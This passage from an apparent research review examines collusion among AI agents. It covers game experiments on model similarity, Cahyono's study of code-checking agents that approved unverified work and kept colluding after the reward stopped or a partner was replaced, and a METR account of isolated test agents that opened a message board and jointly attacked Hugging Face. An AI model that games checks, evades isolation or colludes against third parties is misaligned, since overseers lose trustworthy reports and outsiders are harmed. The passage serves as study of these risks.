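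The researchers then had all 276 pairs, including pairs of copies of the same model, play four games. In the word-guessing game, one model gave a one-word hint and the other guessed the secret word. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar ones, after adjusting for each model's overall performance. The coefficients they report imply gains of about 27% in a game where players contribute to a shared pot and about 24% in a game where both players get nothing if their demands total more than a dollar. In the fourth game, which rewards guessing a number close to two-thirds of the average guess, the gain was only about 4%.

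Internal similarity predicted these results better than family did, although being in the same family had a separate, smaller effect. In the shared-pot and dollar games, internal similarity was also a better predictor than how closely the two players' choices matched. Potter and colleagues found the strongest link with similarity in the models' early layers, which suggests that the models do better together partly because they interpret words in the same way.

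Their definition of cooperation is broad, however. A good guess at a partner's secret word shows that two models understand each other, not that either would give anything up for the other. The shared-pot game comes closer to testing that, because each player can do better by contributing nothing. But nobody outside the pair lost anything in any of the games. The results make it plausible that similar models would collude more effectively if they had a reason to, but they don't show that similar models are more inclined to collude.

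### Replacing one of the colluders

A manager who discovers two agents colluding might replace one of them with a different model. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested such replacements with pairs of agents that checked each other's work on code. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading the partner's complete record of testing it. The channel between them was far too small to carry that record, so an honest agent had to reject everything. But the agents earned points for judging the work correctly, and accepting it usually earned more than rejecting it. An episode counted as collusion when both agents accepted.

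This resembles an A agent approving another A agent's invoices without proper checks, since whoever relies on those checks could lose. The harm is milder than in the pricing markets, because the agents were breaking a rule they could not follow and the work was often sound. When Cahyono made room for complete records and planted faulty work, former colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

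Shared lineage alone did not start collusion in Cahyono's tests. Each of the three models played with copies of itself, and without a reward, none of the 45 pairs colluded even once in ten episodes. But collusion that began with a reward often continued after the reward ended. After the agents read that rewards had stopped, pairs still colluded in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion completely.

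Cahyono then replaced one colluder with a fresh agent while the reward continued. The table shows how often collusion formed again within five episodes.

| Remaining colluder | GPT-6-Luna newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6-Luna** | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| **DeepSeek** | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini** | 47% | 100% | 87% |

Collusion returned on average 79% of the time when the newcomer was a copy of the remaining colluder and 77% of the time when it was a different model, which suggests that shared lineage mattered little. Each model appears equally often as colluder and as newcomer in both averages, so the comparison accounts for some models colluding more readily than others. The newcomer's own readiness to collude made a much bigger difference. Fresh DeepSeek agents accepted unverified work quickly whoever their partner was, and both GPT-6-Luna and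 Gemini colluded more with a DeepSeek newcomer than with a copy of themselves.

These figures are good evidence against an advantage from actually being related, though each comes from only 15 or 30 runs and DeepSeek's are too high for a small effect to show. They are not evidence against a label effect, because the newcomer took over its predecessor's name and neither agent knew about the replacement. In a separate test without rewards, Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna colluders that their partner was new, and they accepted unverified work just as often as before, but the message did not name the newcomer's model. Repeating the replacement with true and false family names would show whether colluders trust a newcomer more readily when they believe it is a relative.

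The collusion began because of an incentive, but it lasted largely because the agents copied their own past behaviour. After the reward stopped, colluders paired with newcomers still accepted between 56% and 99% of the newcomers' work, depending on the model, even though the newcomers accepted none of theirs. The agents were not copying blindly, however, since those with a record of mostly rejecting work began accepting it almost at once when Cahyono changed the rule to allow summaries. They seem to have learned to treat a summary as good enough, and they applied that lesson to any partner. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, fit their behaviour to one rival and tend to stop colluding when that rival changes.

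### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents acting together against a third party arose during a test of hacking ability, not a study of cooperation. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through the test in July 2026 and meant to keep them isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

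This was collusion in the sense used here, because the agents cooperated to pursue their own task at the expense of Hugging Face and OpenAI. They also behaved much like members of a group. One agent reacted to finding the board with "We've found other agents!" Agents shared what they had learned, divided up the work and developed common rules for when to pause or stop. One became a leading coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked their own success by running experiments to gather information for what they called the collective.

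Incentives explain much of this. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they shared the aim of finding another way to get a passing score. A method that worked for one would work for many, which made sharing worthwhile. Correlated choice probably helped too. Agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, so the idea arose more than once among similar agents facing similar obstacles. Copying may then have drawn in others, since agents that arrived later found hundreds of messages and several projects already under way.

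The agents that took risks for the collective are the best evidence of a group preference. But some of them believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they may have had little to lose. Agents also sometimes formed teams with others they called their exact duplicates, meaning agents with the same task. In those cases, they defined the group by task rather than by model.

The incident can't show whether agents favour their own lineage, because every agent involved ran on an OpenAI model and there were no outsiders to treat differently. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and it describes them as often unreliable, so its account of why agents joined is less certain than its account of what they did. A controlled version, with a harmless task and agents from two developers on the same board, could test whether agents shared less with the other developer's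 agents or took fewer risks for them.
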